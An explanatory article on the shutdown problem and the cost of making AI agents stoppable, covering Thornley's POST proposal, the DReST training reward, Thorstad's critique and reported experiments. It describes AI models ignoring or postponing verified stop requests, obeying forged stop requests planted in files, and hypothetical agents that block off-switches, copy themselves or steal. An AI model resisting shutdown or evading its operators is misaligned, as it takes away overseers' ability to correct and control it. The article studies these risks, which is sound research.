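# The cost of making AI agents shutdownable, and the pressure to deploy agents that are harder to interrupt

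## Shutdownable agents and the alignment tax

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions, such as writing and testing code, searching the web, sending messages, or moving files. The people who run such agents sometimes need them to stop because the task has changed, the agent is doing damage, or somebody wants the computers for something else. Researchers have worked since about 2010 on agents that stop reliably on request. These agents may be less capable than agents without that reliability, take longer to train, or get less work done in a day. AI safety researchers call this kind of disadvantage an *alignment tax*. Its size matters because developers can build and sell either kind of agent.

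### The shutdown problem

Nate Soares and colleagues posed the shutdown problem in 2015. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, put it in the form of three conditions. The task is to design a powerful agent that

1. shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button,
2. does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

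The button stands for any order to stop. The agent must be competent because a program that does nothing would otherwise pass. It must not *cause* the order because an agent that preferred shutting down would have a reason to get itself switched off. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) observe in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that it could do this by behaving badly on purpose. David Thorstad (2026) drops this condition in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, since he does not assume anything is wrong with an agent that encourages people to shut it down when its own actions would lead to catastrophe.

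An AI agent could resist shutdown without fearing death, because staying on can serve its goal. An agent whose goal is to discover facts will discover more of them if it keeps running, so blocking an order to stop serves that goal if the agent can do it with little effort. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, which Thornley quotes, is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". ("Goal" and "prefer" are shorthand here for what the agent reliably chooses, whether or not it has an inner life.) The argument applies only if the agent registers that people could shut it down and has some means of interfering. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, meets neither condition, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. The argument also shows only that a goal *can* supply a reason to resist, not that it will. Thorstad points out that an agent may have several goals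 at once, including respect for human preferences, and that staying on can help one goal while harming another.

"Shutdownable" is distinct from *interruptible*, which describes an agent whose operator can halt or override it during a task, after which it may resume. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this case in 2016 and proposed choosing learning algorithms that never reward an agent for avoiding interruption. Thornley and colleagues object that an agent trained this way could still generalise badly and resist interruption once deployed.

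A *corrigible* agent has to do much more. Under the 2015 definition, as Thorstad sets it out, it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves their ability to correct it as the system changes. People disagree about how much active help to require. The primary definition in the corrigibility entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum, leaves out an agent that would rebuild its own broken shutdown button, because people might prefer it to stay passive.

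Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, consider only a single yes-or-no shutdown instruction, because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections. Even this narrow requirement is ambiguous, mostly about timing. The definition in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) allows an agent to resist for a while as long as it shuts down later, which Carey and Everitt's stricter definition rules out. Estimates of how much is lost by stopping an agent therefore depend on whether "stop" means now or after the current job.

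### Stopping disposition and external stop

An agent's *stopping disposition* is its own tendency to accept a stop order, while an *external stop* halts the agent whatever it would have chosen. For example, an agent might be paying supplier invoices overnight when the finance manager notices duplicates and types "stop" into its chat window. If the agent reads the message, stops paying and reports how far it got, it has shown a stopping disposition. If it carries on because only forty invoices remain, the manager can call the IT administrator, who ends the agent's process and revokes its access to the bank. This external stop halts the payments but does not change the agent's disposition, so the agent will ignore the next message too. It is just as possible that an entirely obedient agent keeps paying because the manager types into a channel it does not read and the administrator cannot find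 the right server.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into records of coding work and had seven models respond. Each model could check whether the request carried a trusted operator's signature, and could then stop, postpone, refuse or keep working. Across the seven models, 0.8% of responses did not comply on SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (real developers' recorded sessions). Some of the failures came after the model had verified that the signature was genuine.

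Those findings are about the models' dispositions. On the two benchmarks, the researchers did not execute the commands that the models proposed, so no model had an opportunity to resist an administrator ending its process. The figures therefore do not show that people cannot switch these systems off. Likewise, a company that advertises a kill switch has not shown how its agent responds to a request to shut down.

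An external stop is enough for weak agents. But once an agent can interfere with the stop, for example by copying itself to another server or disabling its own off-switch, the stop works only if the agent leaves it alone. An external stop is mostly engineering around the agent, so the training need not change. A disposition to stop has to come from the training itself, which might make the agent less capable.

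### Where the term came from

The idea of an alignment tax began as a claim about time. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that aligning an advanced AI means writing extra code, doing extra testing and forgoing the fastest way of doing some things. He wrote it for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The surviving version, the Alignment Forum's *Aligning adds time*, lets readers vote on the claim that a careful project would need at least 50% more serial time than one that cut every corner, or two years more, whichever is less.

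Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, widened the question to how a safe system would compare with its rivals on performance, cost and date of arrival. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry cites a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, *Current work in AI alignment*, for a distinction between two responses to the tax. One is to pay it, by persuading individual developers to do so or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or making existing ones easier to align. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits Yudkowsky with the idea and Christiano with popularizing the term.

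The division that most people now use is Jan Leike's. In Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which was online by January 2023, he separated

- the performance tax, meaning whatever the aligned model does worse than an unaligned one;
- the development tax, meaning researchers' time, computing and payments for human feedback;
- the time-to-deployment tax, meaning the delay between having a raw model and having one fit to release.

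Leike worked at OpenAI at the time, and his figures came from InstructGPT, the company's early effort to make GPT-3 follow instructions. He made a rough guess that this work cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. The delay was about nine months for GPT-3 and had since fallen to about three. He proposed measuring the performance tax by the extra computing needed. If the aligned model must produce two answers and keep the better one to match an unaligned model, the tax is 100%.

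He also noticed that the tax can be negative. Alignment training sometimes raised benchmark scores, and most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to raw models of similar size. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes a range from "No Tax", where alignment loses no performance, to "Max Tax", where it loses all performance. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post from September 2024, considers whether the tax can fall below zero. However, InstructGPT is weak evidence on shutdown, because customers liked it for its helpfulness. Willingness to stop is a different property, and its tax could be different.

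### The tax as a fraction

The part of the alignment tax that comes from making an agent shutdownable is the *shutdownability tax*. It is convenient to write it as a fraction of what the unrestricted agent would deliver:

**tax = (V<sub>unrestricted</sub> − V<sub>shutdownable</sub>) / V<sub>unrestricted</sub>**

V is the value of the agent's work over some period, minus the cost of producing it. If an unrestricted agent's work is worth $100 an hour after costs and the shutdownable agent's is worth $95, the tax is 5%. A tax of zero is called "No Tax", and a tax of one (100%) is called "Max Tax".

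The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to decide what counts as value, and that choice can change the sign of the answer. In *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) give a language model a test question about summarising a legal case. By default, there is a 65% chance that the model shuts down early, with a summary that scores 3 out of 10, and a 35% chance that it shuts down late, with one that scores 9. The model can spend time on a script that changes the chances to 25% for early shutdown and 75% for late, but doing so lowers the summary's score by two points in both cases.

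Leaving the chances alone gives an expected score of 5.10 and writing the script gives 5.50, so an agent that declines to meddle gives up 0.40 out of 5.50, a tax of about 7%. If we instead mark each summary against the best one possible in the running time the agent actually had, the agent that declined gets full marks and the agent that meddled gets about two thirds, so the tax is well below zero.

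Cullen and colleagues use the second kind of measure, here called *conditional usefulness*. They grant that the expected score, or *total return*, is closer to what people ordinarily mean by useful. They avoid it because a high total return can require the agent to prefer longer runs, and an agent with that preference is liable to resist shutdown. That is a fair reason for choosing a training target, but a customer who wants the summary will still care about total return.

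### Where the cost falls

Some of the cost can arise before anyone uses the agent. Training for shutdownability might remove capability, leaving the finished agent worse at its job however long the developer trains it. Or the agent might reach the same standard but need more practice, and this extra practice is the *training tax*. When Thornley and colleagues call the shutdownability tax "small", they mean the training tax. Their agents, which collected coins in a simple grid, did not need many more practice runs than ordinary ones. An agent with a small training tax could still have a large loss of total return.

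The rest of the tax arises when the agent is in use, and it doesn't clearly fit any of Leike's three headings. Stopping an agent can destroy work. In one of the tests by Biyani and colleagues, the model Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine and postponed it anyway, because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". This was a failure to comply with a stop order, but complying would have caused a real loss.

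An agent that stops too readily also loses work when people with no authority over it tell it to stop. When the same researchers removed the signature check and hid stop requests in files that the models read during Terminal-Bench tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped on 26 of 32 tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B stopped on none, but it had also failed to comply with 47.5% of the genuine requests on that benchmark. Giving agents a way to tell genuine requests from forged ones is therefore part of the alignment tax of making them stop reliably.

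Waiting for human approval also delays an agent's work, even when the answer is yes. An agent that pauses for a person to approve its next step does nothing until the person answers, which may take five hours if it pauses at three in the morning. Such pauses are more a matter of interruptibility than of shutdown.

Lost capability, extra training and routine pauses burden the operator on every task, whether or not an order to stop ever comes. Other losses occur only on tasks where an order arrives. The 7% in the legal example is entirely of this second kind, because in a run that goes to full length, the agent that left the chances alone scores 9 and the agent that meddled with them scores 7.

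The value lost by making an agent stoppable can depend heavily on how often it is stopped. As an invented example, suppose stoppability takes 2% off the value of every task, and a stop halves the value of the task it interrupts. The total loss is about 3% if one task in fifty gets a stop order, and over 14% if one in four does, even though the agent is the same.

The losses from shutdown are also easy to overestimate. An external stop that works would leave the job unfinished even with an unrestricted agent, so the comparison should count only the stops that the unrestricted agent would have evaded or ignored. Operators mostly order a stop because they expect to benefit from it. When a team has cancelled a task, for example, finishing it may achieve nothing and only use up computing time.

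People who accept these definitions still disagree about the size of the tax and its effects. Thornley and his co-authors think that shutdownable agents can be almost as useful as ordinary ones, because an agent can be neutral about how long it runs and still do its best with whatever time it gets. Thorstad expects that kind of neutrality to reduce performance a great deal, and Thornley's own theorem that more patient agents will give up more to control the shutdown button suggests that usefulness and shutdownability do conflict. Another view, which builds on Leike's point about markets, is that even a modest tax will send customers to a competitor whose agents carry on through interruptions. A fourth is that a reliable stop is worth the tax, since whoever deploys an agent that will not stop has to bear the damage it does.

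## The view that shutdownable agents can be almost as useful

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) argues that developers can train agents to have no preference about how long they run, and that such agents would almost never resist shutdown but could still pursue goals effectively.

He offers the idea as a third line of defence. Developers will probably first try to build agents that always do what people want, and failing that, agents that are reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Both are hard to train because they depend on complicated human preferences. For example, training would have to teach an agent that avoiding an early shutdown by manipulating its user counts as resistance, but avoiding it by doing good work does not. His proposal depends only on how long the agent runs, which a developer can easily observe.

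### Preferences only between runs of equal length

A *trajectory* is roughly the whole working life of an agent, and its *trajectory-length* is how long the agent runs before it shuts down. Thornley proposes training agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or *POST*:

1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
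2. The agent lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

An agent counts as preferring X to Y if it would always choose X, and as lacking a preference if it would choose between them at random. Suppose an agent earns money for its user. It always chooses a one-hour run that earns $20 over a one-hour run that earns $10. But it chooses at random between a one-hour run that earns $10 and a two-hour run that earns $1,000.

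This design looks bad for business. It is a response to two theorems, one by Soares and colleagues and one by Thornley, about agents that can rank every pair of outcomes. Such an agent might value running for a short time and running for a long time exactly equally. If the longer run then gets slightly better, the agent prefers it and may resist shutdown. If the longer run gets slightly worse, the agent prefers the shorter one and may try to get itself switched off. The agent is safe only when it values the two exactly equally, which will rarely be the case.

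Under POST, an agent never comes to prefer the long run, no matter how much better that run gets. Decision theorists call preferences with gaps like this *incomplete*, and people seem to have them too. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Unlike the gaps that POST requires, a person's gap closes if the improvement is big enough.

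One worry is that a clever agent might fill in its missing preferences to protect itself from bad trades. A series of trades can leave some agents with incomplete preferences paying for an option they could have had for free. Thornley replies that the agent could protect itself equally well by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers think sticking to a plan in this way is irrational, but Thornley only needs it to be possible, because he is trying to build an agent.

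### From random choice to neutrality

An agent that chooses at random between long and short runs might seem likely to toss a coin over whether to obey a stop order. Thornley thinks not, because agents outside training never choose a trajectory-length directly. An agent that blocks its off-switch might still shut down early, and one that leaves the switch alone might run for weeks. Its real choices are between *lotteries*, meaning sets of possible trajectories with a probability for each. Every available lottery includes the same possible lengths, and only the odds differ. (A competent agent, he argues, would never treat any length as strictly impossible, since no later evidence could then change its mind.)

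He then needs a principle that connects random choice to behaviour under uncertainty. The principle is that an agent with no preference between several outcomes will not give anything up to change their odds. His example is an ice cream shop that gives away a cone and spins a wheel to pick the flavour. A customer with no preference among the flavours would not pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel.

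He expects ordinary training to teach agents this principle. If a coffee-fetching agent has no preference between two identical cups but bribes the barista for the right-hand one, it wastes its user's money, and training will discourage this.

An agent that satisfies POST has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. This makes it *neutral*, meaning that it never gives anything up to shift probability between trajectory-lengths. More precisely, suppose options X and Y have the same possible lengths, and X is at least as good as Y at every length and better at some length. A neutral agent always chooses X, no matter how the probability of each length differs between the two.

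Thornley's example is an agent that has learned to care only about making paperclips. People want to shut it down. If it resists, it will give up one paperclip but be much more likely to run for longer.

| Option | Paperclips if it runs one step | Paperclips if it runs two steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

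An agent that maximised its expected total would resist, since Resist gives an expected 1.8 paperclips and Allow gives 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options at each length separately. If it runs for one step, Allow gives 1 paperclip and Resist gives 0. If it runs for two, Allow gives 3 and Resist gives 2. Allow is better at both lengths, so the agent allows shutdown, even though nobody wanted it to have that goal.

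The same reasoning applies wherever resisting shutdown makes the agent worse off at some trajectory length and better off at none. Thornley thinks this is true in almost every situation, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used to pursue its goal.

The weakest part of the case is the step from random choice in training to neutrality in use. Thornley and colleagues call their argument for this step plausible but "somewhat speculative", and they plan to test whether language-model agents follow the principle that they should not give anything up to change how long they are likely to run. An agent could learn to vary its running time in training and still give something up to extend it in an unfamiliar situation.

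### How a neutral agent can still invest

Neutrality determines what the agent should do only when one option is at least as good at every length. Most useful work involves giving something up now for a larger return later, so it doesn't meet this condition. In a case called Exploit or Invest, an agent is trying to increase its user's bank balance. *Exploit* adds $1 at the first step and nothing at the second. *Invest* adds nothing at the first step and $3 at the second. The agent has a 1% chance of shutting down before the second step, whichever it chooses.

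Exploit is better if the run is short and Invest is better if it is long, so neutrality leaves the choice open. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, *Neutrality+*. It tells the agent to choose X over Y whenever

**Σ<sub>l</sub> u<sub>l</sub>(X) > Σ<sub>l</sub> u<sub>l</sub>(Y)**

where l stands for a trajectory-length, the sum runs over all the possible lengths, and u<sub>l</sub>(X) is the expected utility of X if the run turns out to have length l. An ordinary maximiser of expected utility would multiply each term by the probability of that length. Neutrality+ leaves those probabilities out, so the agent gains nothing by changing them.

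Exploit scores 1 for the short run and 1 for the long run, a total of 2. Invest scores 0 and 3, a total of 3, so the agent invests. In the paperclip case, Allow scores 1 + 3 = 4 and Resist scores 0 + 2 = 2, so the same agent still allows shutdown. Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do will affect their chance of dying at any moment. If that chance were small, they would still save money and plan ahead, but they would not try to prolong their life.

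The derivation also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility in the ordinary way among runs of the same length, has transitive preferences, and is indifferent to swapping one part of a lottery for an equally good part. He regards these as requirements for pursuing any goal competently.

A plain sum gives every length equal weight, which can make the agent too short-sighted. Suppose Invest returned $1.50 instead of $3. It would score 1.5 against Exploit's 2, so the agent would take the dollar, even though investing has an expected return of about $1.49. Developers can correct this by weighting the lengths differently. With weights of 0.01 for the short run and 0.99 for the long one, Invest scores 1.485 and Exploit scores 1. They can choose weights that make the agent act as if it believed any given odds for the lengths, as long as it treats those odds as beyond its control.

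However, those weights are set in training and don't change with the agent's beliefs. If the agent learned in the morning that its operator would probably close the project that night, it would still plan for the next month. Its work would lose some value whenever the real odds of shutdown differed from the odds built into it.

### Where a neutral agent might still resist

The feature that lets the agent invest also weakens the argument for safety. Suppose the paperclip agent expects to make 10 paperclips at the second step if it resists and is still running, perhaps because surviving would be evidence that it is powerful. Resist then scores 0 if the run is short and 10 if it is long, while Allow scores 1 and 3. This choice has the same form as the one between Exploit and Invest. Neutrality therefore no longer rules out resisting, and if Neutrality+ simply adds the scores, it requires resisting,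 by 10 to 4.

Thornley expects this to matter little in practice. If surviving after a struggle is evidence of power, surviving after barely trying is stronger evidence, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. In his example, this token effort raises its chance of a longer run from 10% to 10.01%. Surviving after *allowing* shutdown is also good news for the agent, because it suggests that people will let it get on with its work. Evidence of this kind matters less as the agent becomes surer of its own abilities. These are reasonable predictions about how agents will see their situation, but they are less certain than the theorem.

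A related problem is that an agent can make commitments before it receives some news. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the agent can earn an extra $3 in a long run. If the news is good, shutdown will probably come before the agent can collect the $3. Before the toss, the agent could build a robot that resists shutdown only if the news is good. The agent earns $2 in a short run with or without the robot. But the robot increases the share of long runs in which the agent collects the extra $3, which raises the average earnings of a long run from $2.50 to about $3.33. A neutral agent would therefore build the robot if it were free.

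If the robot costs $1, an agent following Neutrality+ would leave things alone, by 4.5 to about 3.3. On these figures, it would build the robot only if the robot cost less than about 42 cents. Thornley adds that a neutral agent would use the cheapest method even if it was obvious to everyone, so people could notice and shut the agent down. Unless it committed in advance, the agent has no reason to resist after it hears the news, because resisting would again leave it worse off at each length.

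An agent might also prevent its own shutdown by accident. For example, a paperclip agent could build its factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient place. The remedy is ordinary safety engineering, with several independent ways to shut the agent down. Here the proposal relies on an external means of shutdown as well as the agent's disposition to stop.

### Training with the DReST reward

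To train agents to satisfy POST, Thornley and colleagues use a reward function called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays a series of rounds in environments that look identical to it. In their coin-collecting grid, it can press a button that delays shutdown, which makes its trajectory longer. The agent gets less reward for choosing a trajectory-length that it has already chosen often in the series. It cannot see or remember its earlier choices.

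The reward for collecting a coin, in the notation of Cullen and colleagues, is

**λ<sup>a − (i−1)/k</sup> × c/m**

where

- c is the value of the coin;
- m is the greatest total value of coins that the agent could collect in a run of the length it has chosen;
- λ (lambda) is a constant between 0 and 1;
- i is the number of the current round, starting from 1;
- a is the number of earlier rounds in the series in which the agent chose the same length as it has now;
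- k is the number of different lengths available.

The fraction c/m rewards the agent for doing well in the time it has. Suppose the agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run and one worth 4 in a long run. If its reward were the coin's value, it would learn to always take the long run. Dividing by m, which is 2 for the short run and 4 for the long one, gives it a reward of 1 for the best coin in either case.

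The other factor rewards variety. If the agent had spread its earlier choices evenly, it would have chosen each length (i−1)/k times. The exponent is the number of times it actually chose the current length, minus that even share. Since λ is less than 1, a positive exponent reduces the reward and a negative one increases it.

With λ = 0.9 and two available lengths, an agent that always collects the best coin it can reach earns 1 in round one, because a and the exponent are both 0. In round two, (i−1)/k is 0.5. If the agent repeats its first length, a is 1 and the exponent is 0.5, so it earns 0.9<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 0.95. If it switches, a is 0 and the exponent is −0.5, so it earns about 1.05.

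An agent would earn the most reward by switching lengths every time, but an agent that cannot remember its last choice cannot do that on purpose. It can only choose each length with some fixed probability. Always taking the long run earns about 1.95 over the two rounds. Taking it nine times out of ten earns 1.97 on average, and choosing each length half the time earns just over 2.00, the most an agent without memory can average. These differences are small compared with the loss from leaving a coin behind, which forfeits the reward for a whole round.

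Thornley and colleagues prove that this holds in general. In any series of more than one round, a policy that maximises expected reward under DReST is maximally neutral and has the highest possible conditional usefulness. "Neutral" here refers to a score for randomness, the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice of length:

**neutrality = −Σ<sub>l</sub> p<sub>l</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>l</sub>**

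where p<sub>l</sub> is the probability that the agent's run has length l. With two lengths, the score is 0 for an agent that always picks the same one and 1 for an agent that picks each half the time. A high score does not by itself show that the agent would refuse to pay for a longer run, which is what neutrality means outside these experiments.

The theorem also applies only to the best possible policy, which training may not reach, although the agents trained so far mostly score well on both measures. Outside a small grid, calculating m, the most that an agent could achieve in a given time, could take a great deal of computation. Cullen and colleagues say that a rough estimate is enough, because the argument for neutrality only requires the agent to choose reasonably randomly. If the estimates are poor, the developer can choose a lower λ, which strengthens the reward for variety.

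### Reasons to expect a low tax

POST leaves developers almost complete freedom over what the agent does within a run of any given length. Thornley says the only sort of preference they need to avoid in practice is valuing acts of resistance for their own sake. They can choose whatever reward would make an ordinary agent good at its job and multiply it by the DReST factor. They can also reward the agent for finishing sooner, so an agent with no preference about its running time need not work slowly.

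DReST could have added a lot of training, since it makes the agent repeat the same environment many times. But the agent learns two things from every round, because the reward depends both on the length it chose and on what it achieved in that time. Thornley and colleagues say this is why their agents needed few extra rounds to become competent. The same may not be true of difficult tasks, because an ordinary agent could use those rounds to practise on a greater variety of problems.

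Neutral agents can also protect themselves when shutdown isn't involved. In one of Thornley's examples, a rubbish-collecting robot has to cross a busy road. If it crosses at once, it has an even chance of earning 4 units of utility or of being hit and earning nothing, for an average of 2. If it waits for a gap in the traffic, it earns 3 for certain. The robot waits because being hit doesn't count as shutdown. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so a wrecked robot that hasn't received the signal still counts as running, and the crash lowers the value of the run without changing its length.

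His remaining reason is that developers get more than one attempt at making the agent useful. People often describe alignment as hard because a powerful agent with the wrong goals might not allow a second try. On this proposal, only POST has to be right the first time. If an agent satisfies POST but does poor work, developers can shut it down and retrain it until it is useful.

So a neutral agent can probably do well with the time it gets, but Cullen and colleagues leave measuring its total return to future work.

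### Recklessness about early shutdown

Thornley concedes that neutral agents would be reckless, much as a person might be if they were certain that nothing could affect their chance of dying. These agents will accept a small gain for each possible time of shutdown, even if it makes early shutdown very likely. In his case Work or Steal, an agent that cares about its user's bank balance can earn $1 legally or steal $2. Theft will probably lead people to shut it down. If it survives to the next step, it earns another $100 either way, so stealing yields $1 more whether or not it is shut down early.

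| Option | Balance added if shutdown is early | Balance added if shutdown is late | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 (1% likely) | $101 (99% likely) | $100 |
| Steal | $2 (99% likely) | $102 (1% likely) | $3 |

Stealing brings in a dollar more at each length, so a neutral agent steals. The shutdownability tax in this example is 97%, measured by expected total return. Conditional usefulness would not reveal this loss, because Steal scores 100% by collecting all the money available at each length, while Work scores about 98.5%. In an experiment that reports only conditional usefulness, an agent could therefore get a perfect score even if it would be disastrous for its owner.

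Thornley replies that every approach short of full alignment will produce agents that sometimes make choices people dislike. Thornley also argues that the damage is limited, because an agent that steals and then lets people shut it down is much less dangerous than one that steals and prevents shutdown. After shutting the agent down, people can retrain it to care about the law. If retraining lowers the value of the theft from 2 to 0, working is better at both lengths, so the agent works.

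The retraining is easier than the 97% loss suggests. The agent ignores the $100 it is likely to lose, so its only incentive to steal is the extra dollar, and any penalty worth more than a dollar outweighs it. But that penalty deters only theft. A sales agent might be able to win a few extra orders by sending customers far too many messages, even though their complaints would get it switched off within a day. An ordinary agent would hold back to keep selling. A neutral one needs a separate penalty for pestering people, and its developers may not think of that until the complaints arrive.

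Thornley accepts that retraining leaves the recklessness in place. He expects developers to remove its bad effects one at a time by building more of what people care about into the agent's goals. The loss of total return would then depend on how many of these effects they find before deploying the agent. Thorstad is much less hopeful about the result.

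## The view that shutdownability costs a great deal of capability

Thorstad thinks that making agents neutral about how long they run will greatly reduce their performance, and that nobody has shown the danger to be serious enough to justify that loss. Thornley's theorem about patience gives another reason to expect a large loss. Yudkowsky and Soares go further, arguing that the willingness to accept correction conflicts with the abilities that make an agent effective.

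### The value of running longer

Thorstad compares a neutral agent to someone with a bad argument for not paying taxes. The person reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for nonpayment, they will wish they had kept the money, so they should keep it. This ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thorstad argues that a neutral agent makes the same mistake, because it does its best with a run of any given length but ignores that it could make the run longer.

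His example is a coin-collecting grid like the one in Cullen and colleagues' experiments. A run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent often learns to press the button because it then has time to collect both coins. An agent trained with the DReST reward presses it only about half the time. This agent still gets the maximum score for conditional usefulness, but it collects fewer coins on average. The gap can be as large as you like if a long run gives access to enough extra coins.

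Suppose a short run yields 2 and a long run yields 4. A default agent, trained with no shutdown provision, always takes the long run and gets 4. An agent that chooses each length half the time averages 3, a loss of 25%. If the long run yields 1,000, the default agent gets 1,000 and the randomising agent averages 501, a loss of 49.9%. The absolute loss has no limit, as Thorstad says, but the fractional loss stays below one half because the randomising agent still takes the long run half the time.

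With k possible lengths, an agent that chooses evenly takes the best one in every k runs. If v<sub>l</sub> is the value of a run of length l and v<sub>max</sub> is the value of the best run, then

**fractional loss = 1 − (Σ<sub>l</sub> v<sub>l</sub>) / (k × v<sub>max</sub>) < 1 − 1/k**

as long as every run yields something. For two lengths the limit is 50%, but for ten it is 90%, so an agent with many possible stopping times could lose most of its value. Developers could reduce the loss by accepting less randomness. In the example with yields of 2 and 4, an agent that takes the long run 80% of the time gets 3.6, a loss of 10%, and still scores 0.72 out of 1 for neutrality.

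### Choices outside training

These losses all come from choosing at random between lengths, which Thornley doesn't expect agents to do once they are in use. As far as length goes, their options would then differ only in the odds of each length, and a neutral agent doesn't choose at random between such options if one is at least as good at every length and better at some length.

This answers the calculation, but it doesn't remove the loss. Suppose an agent can pick up a coin worth 2 straight away, or spend that time pressing a button that makes a long run likely. In a long run, it has time to collect coins worth 4 in total either way. With some invented odds, the choice looks like this:

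| Option | Coins if the run is short | Coins if the run is long | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 2 (90% likely) | 4 (10% likely) | 2.2 |
| Press the button | 0 (10% likely) | 4 (90% likely) | 3.6 |

A neutral agent always leaves the button alone, because it does better that way in a short run and equally well in a long one. It loses 1.4 out of 3.6, or 39%, compared with the 25% it would lose by randomising. If the long run were worth 1,000, the expected value would be 101.8 for leaving the button alone and 900 for pressing it, so the agent would lose 89%. The limit of one half no longer applies because an agent that randomises gets the long run half the time, while one that reliably refuses to give anything up for a long run may hardly ever get one. The loss in Thornley's own example of the agent that steals is 97%, which exceeds one half for the same reason.

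Thornley, writing before Thorstad, also has an answer to the tax analogy. In a case he takes from the philosopher James Joyce, a shady character offers to protect your parked car for $10. Whether you come back to an intact windscreen or a smashed one, you would rather have kept the $10. But you should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely and you prefer losing $10 to losing the windscreen. The taxpayer likewise prefers paying and staying free to keeping the money and going to jail. A neutral agent has no preference of this kind between a long run and a short one, so it isn't making the mistake of a taxpayer who refuses to pay.

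That is a good defence of the agent's rationality, but it doesn't help the user. The user may strongly prefer a long run that yields 4 to a short run that yields 2, and loses the difference if the agent chooses the short run.

How much the user loses in practice depends on who decides how long the agent runs. This is usually the operator, who can keep the agent running if they are happy with its work, without the agent giving anything up. Thorstad says that longer runs are valuable because agents can keep doing useful things, but a neutral agent can do this too if people give it the time.

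The loss arises when the agent must give something up to keep running. For example, a research agent's funders might renew its project only if it spends a day writing a progress report. The report adds nothing to its findings in a run of any given length, so a neutral agent that cares only about findings will skip it and let the project end. As with stealing, developers could correct this by retraining the agent once they noticed.

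### Whether the danger justifies the price

Thorstad's case against giving up capability to make agents shutdownable concerns the danger that agents will resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He thinks the usual arguments fall well short of showing that this is likely. An agent might resist shutdown because it can achieve more by staying on, but a catastrophe would badly set back many of the goals it might have. The experiments in which language models resisted shutdown don't settle the matter either, since the tasks in the most thorough of them involved no significant harm.

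According to a theorem of Thornley's, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will reliably try to prevent shutdown. Thorstad replies that this describes what the agent wants before anyone has asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat things it picks up on a walk but drops them when told to, because it would then rather drop them than disobey. A request to shut down could similarly change an agent's choice, both because the request is evidence that carrying on will turn out badly and because an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason not to ignore it.

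Thorstad also rejects a formal result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any of the reward functions that fit its behaviour in training. In an unfamiliar situation with one way to shut down and many ways to carry on, most of those reward functions can favour carrying on. As a counterexample, Thorstad describes a person who comes across an unattended albino snake. The person could steal it, kill it or use it to scare children, but having several bad options doesn't make them much less likely to walk away. They have learned that stealing is wrong, and they apply this to snakes they have never seen. Thorstad thinks that current AI systems generalise from training in a similar way.

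These replies show that the arguments for danger need more support, but not that agents will comply. Thorstad's dog has learned to care what he wants, and Thornley proposes neutrality as a safeguard in case training fails to teach agents to care what people want. Thorstad accepts that some safety measures, such as privacy protection, are worth a loss of performance, so the disagreement is largely about how likely that failure is and how bad it would be.

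Most operators also have ordinary reasons to want an agent they can shut down. If an agent is deleting the wrong files, its operator wants to stop it even though humanity is in no danger. Showing that catastrophe is unlikely would weaken the case for accepting a very high shutdownability tax, but it would not remove these everyday benefits.

### Patience and control of the button

A useful agent has to be patient, meaning it will accept less now to get more later. Thornley proved in *The shutdown problem* that, under certain conditions, more patient agents will give up more to control the shutdown button.

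He illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. Suppose the agent would rather find no facts today and 101 tomorrow than 50 today and none tomorrow, and is indifferent between finding none tomorrow and being off tomorrow. It would then also rather find none today and 101 tomorrow than find 50 today and be off tomorrow. So it would be willing to give up today's 50 facts to block the button if it had to do that to keep running tomorrow.

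The general argument has the same form. Let i be the agent's utility at an earlier step and j its utility at a later one. A patient agent will give up some amount e at the earlier step to gain k times e at the later one. If it would also rather reach the later step than shut down before it, then

**(i − e, j + ke) ≻ (i, j) ≻ (i, shutdown)**

where X ≻ Y means that the agent prefers X to Y. Its preferences are transitive, so it prefers the first outcome to the last and will give up e to avoid shutting down. An agent that would rather shut down than get j will, by similar reasoning, give something up to *cause* the shutdown. The more patient the agent, the smaller k can be. For the same later gain, it will make a larger sacrifice.

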